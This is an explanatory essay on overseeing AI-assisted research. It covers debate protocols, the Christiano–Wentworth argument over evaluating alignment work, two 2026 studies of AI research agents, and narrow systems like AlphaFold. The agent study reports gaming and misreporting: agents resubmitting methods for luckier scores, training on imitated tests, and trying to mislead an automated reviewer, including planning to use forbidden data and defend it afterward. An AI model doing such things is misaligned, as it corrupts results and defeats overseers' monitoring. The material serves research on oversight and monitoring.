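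A dishonest debater can also split a false argument into so many plausible steps that an honest opponent can't find the bad one. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a debate protocol that addresses this problem. They proved that with it, an honest debater can win without much more computation than the opponent, provided the answer isn't too sensitive to small errors in the steps.

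Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, argue that existing debate and decomposition methods still have no good way to combine related evidence. Safety tests that share an assumption can all miss the same dangerous model, just as AI checkers that share a blind spot can all accept the same bad proof. Judges could assess every test correctly and still be far too confident in the overall conclusion.

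### Christiano and Wentworth on checking alignment research

Christiano and John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, have had a long argument over whether good alignment research is easier to recognise than to produce.

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed building AI systems just good enough to help with alignment. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he wrote that people could have AI generate most alignment work and concentrate on evaluating it, "which I claim is a lot easier".

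In the 2022 discussion of Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Wentworth objected that developers who select proposals that look good to a reviewer also select ones that fool the reviewer. Christiano replied that the danger depends on the field. He said that people can recognise good work much more easily than they can produce it in mathematics, physics and computer science, and he placed alignment somewhere in the middle. Wentworth answered that checking is easy in those fields because they have precise concepts, which alignment lacks.

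Another participant illustrated the objection with hypothetical numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals would look promising to a reviewer and 2¹⁰⁰ of these are correct, then only 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ of the promising proposals is correct. Picking one just because it looks promising would practically never give a correct one, so something other than the reviewer's approval has to guide the search towards correct proposals.

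Christiano pointed out that this argument applies equally to proposals from people. People don't pick at random from everything that looks convincing, so counting the possibilities is little help in judging how often they are right. He accepted that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but he thought good work soon becomes easier when the evaluation is long and the critics are well informed. Wentworth replied that human researchers can examine their own reasoning as well as its result, whereas an AI system might reason in an alien way and present a fake human-style explanation.

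Christiano and Wentworth agreed on the source of their disagreement. Christiano thinks people should decide whether to delegate alignment research based on how well they can evaluate it. Wentworth thinks evaluating the research won't become easier than generating it until the evaluators are close to perfect.

Wentworth gave everyday examples in a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. A badly placed chair and screen can give someone a sore neck hours later, and the person may not realise why. He thinks most household goods have such flaws because buyers don't know what to look for, so companies have little reason to fix them. One reader objected that a refrigerator's hidden flaws are irrelevant unless building a better refrigerator is easier than noticing them. Wentworth replied that delegation fails if even one property is both hard to check and necessary for human survival,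 so his case doesn't require most properties to be hard to check. Some readers disputed his account of Christiano's views.

The science disputes provide evidence for both Christiano and Wentworth. Cheetham and Seshadri could not have produced GNoME's list by hand, but they could recognise its faults. Once Juelsholt pointed out that MatterGen's developers had set the atoms' vibration to zero, other crystallographers could check this in the settings file. That fits Christiano's view that informed critics make evaluation much easier. But the referees had missed this setting, and the critics of all three systems knew to look for disorder because chemists had studied it for decades. Nobody has comparable experience with the failures of AI systems more capable than people, so Wentworth's worry is more serious for alignment than for claims about crystals.

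Leike took a middle position in the 2022 discussion. He doubted that unaided people could reliably reject every bad proposal, but he was optimistic about people with AI assistance. OSVERIFY's results partly support his view, since it found proof errors that people had missed but could then confirm.

### Two tests of AI researchers

Two studies from 2026 gave research tasks to the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, and got very different results.

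*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports an experiment in which teams of five agents tried to reduce one of ten known failures in small language models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistaken beliefs. The agents proposed training methods, and each method got about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five public tests. It multiplied the gains, so a method scored zero if it didn't improve the result on every test. The researchers hid one further test from the agents.

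For all ten failures, the agents' top method improved the model on the hidden test. The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the comparison favoured the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was partly luck.

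In another test, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 help align a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, by choosing its training data. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix. Two of the three researchers have ties to Anthropic.

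After each run, a monitor read the agents' full records and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and in ten it had imitated a test in its training data. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer that had to approve its plan. One of these agents planned to use forbidden training data and reasoned that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". A few cases involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating.

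If people had instead audited 100 of the 1,601 methods at random, they would have had about a 60% chance of missing all eight attempts to mislead the reviewer. The monitor avoided this problem by reading everything. But it ran on Claude Opus 4.8, like the agents, so it may miss the same problems they do, and the 2.4% figure includes only the cheating it detected. Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to evade detection, and warn that the approach can't be used for failures too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test.

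In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks without a score. The tasks were the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of computing credit for the model and additional computers for experiments. One author from each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a NeurIPS referee would.

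Both authors rejected the work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing almost every technical problem. But they abandoned ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that none would, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

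The agents also had AI reviewers. The one built into the system never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed serious problems alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether this reviewer can recognise a good paper or rejects everything.

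Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the work, and they had their own preferred approach to the question. Repeating one task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one model, though newer models may do better.

The two studies differ in more than whether they had a score, but together they suggest that AI agents are currently much better at research when a program can measure success. That is a problem for oversight, because people most need help with the questions that no program can score. The experts in the second study easily recognised poor work, which is encouraging, but they had already spent months answering the same questions, and overseers of a more capable system could not have done that. A harder test would use AI-written papers that persuade such experts, and then check how many of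 those papers are wrong.

### The case for narrow systems

Relying on AI systems that do a single job could avoid part of the problem. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) distinguishes specialised scientific AI, such as AlphaFold, from agents that break a large goal into steps and carry them out. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from many limited services, without building a general agent that pursues goals of its own.

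A system like AlphaFold lacks much of what makes AI hard to oversee. It predicts the shape of a protein and takes no further action, and its developers trained it on experimental structures rather than biologists' approval, so its errors are accidental. A biologist who needs one structure can test that prediction in the laboratory without trusting the other 200 million.

Checking outputs one at a time doesn't work when people use them in bulk. AlphaMissense labelled about 64 million gene variants as likely harmful or likely benign. If its 90% accuracy on known variants held for all of them, about 6.4 million labels would be wrong. A doctor can look for more evidence about one patient's variant, but a company that uses the whole catalogue to look for drug targets has to accept some errors. It can estimate how many by checking a random sample. This works better here than for an AI agent, because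 the errors aren't strategic and no single one is likely to be catastrophic.

Narrow systems also can't replace agents for every purpose. None could take on the open-ended questions that Kirgis and colleagues set, so developers who want automated research will keep building agents. People can also combine narrow programs into a much broader system. At the A-Lab, separate programs proposed recipes, identified the products and planned the next attempt. Together they decided what the laboratory had made, and testing each one separately would not have shown whether those decisions were right.
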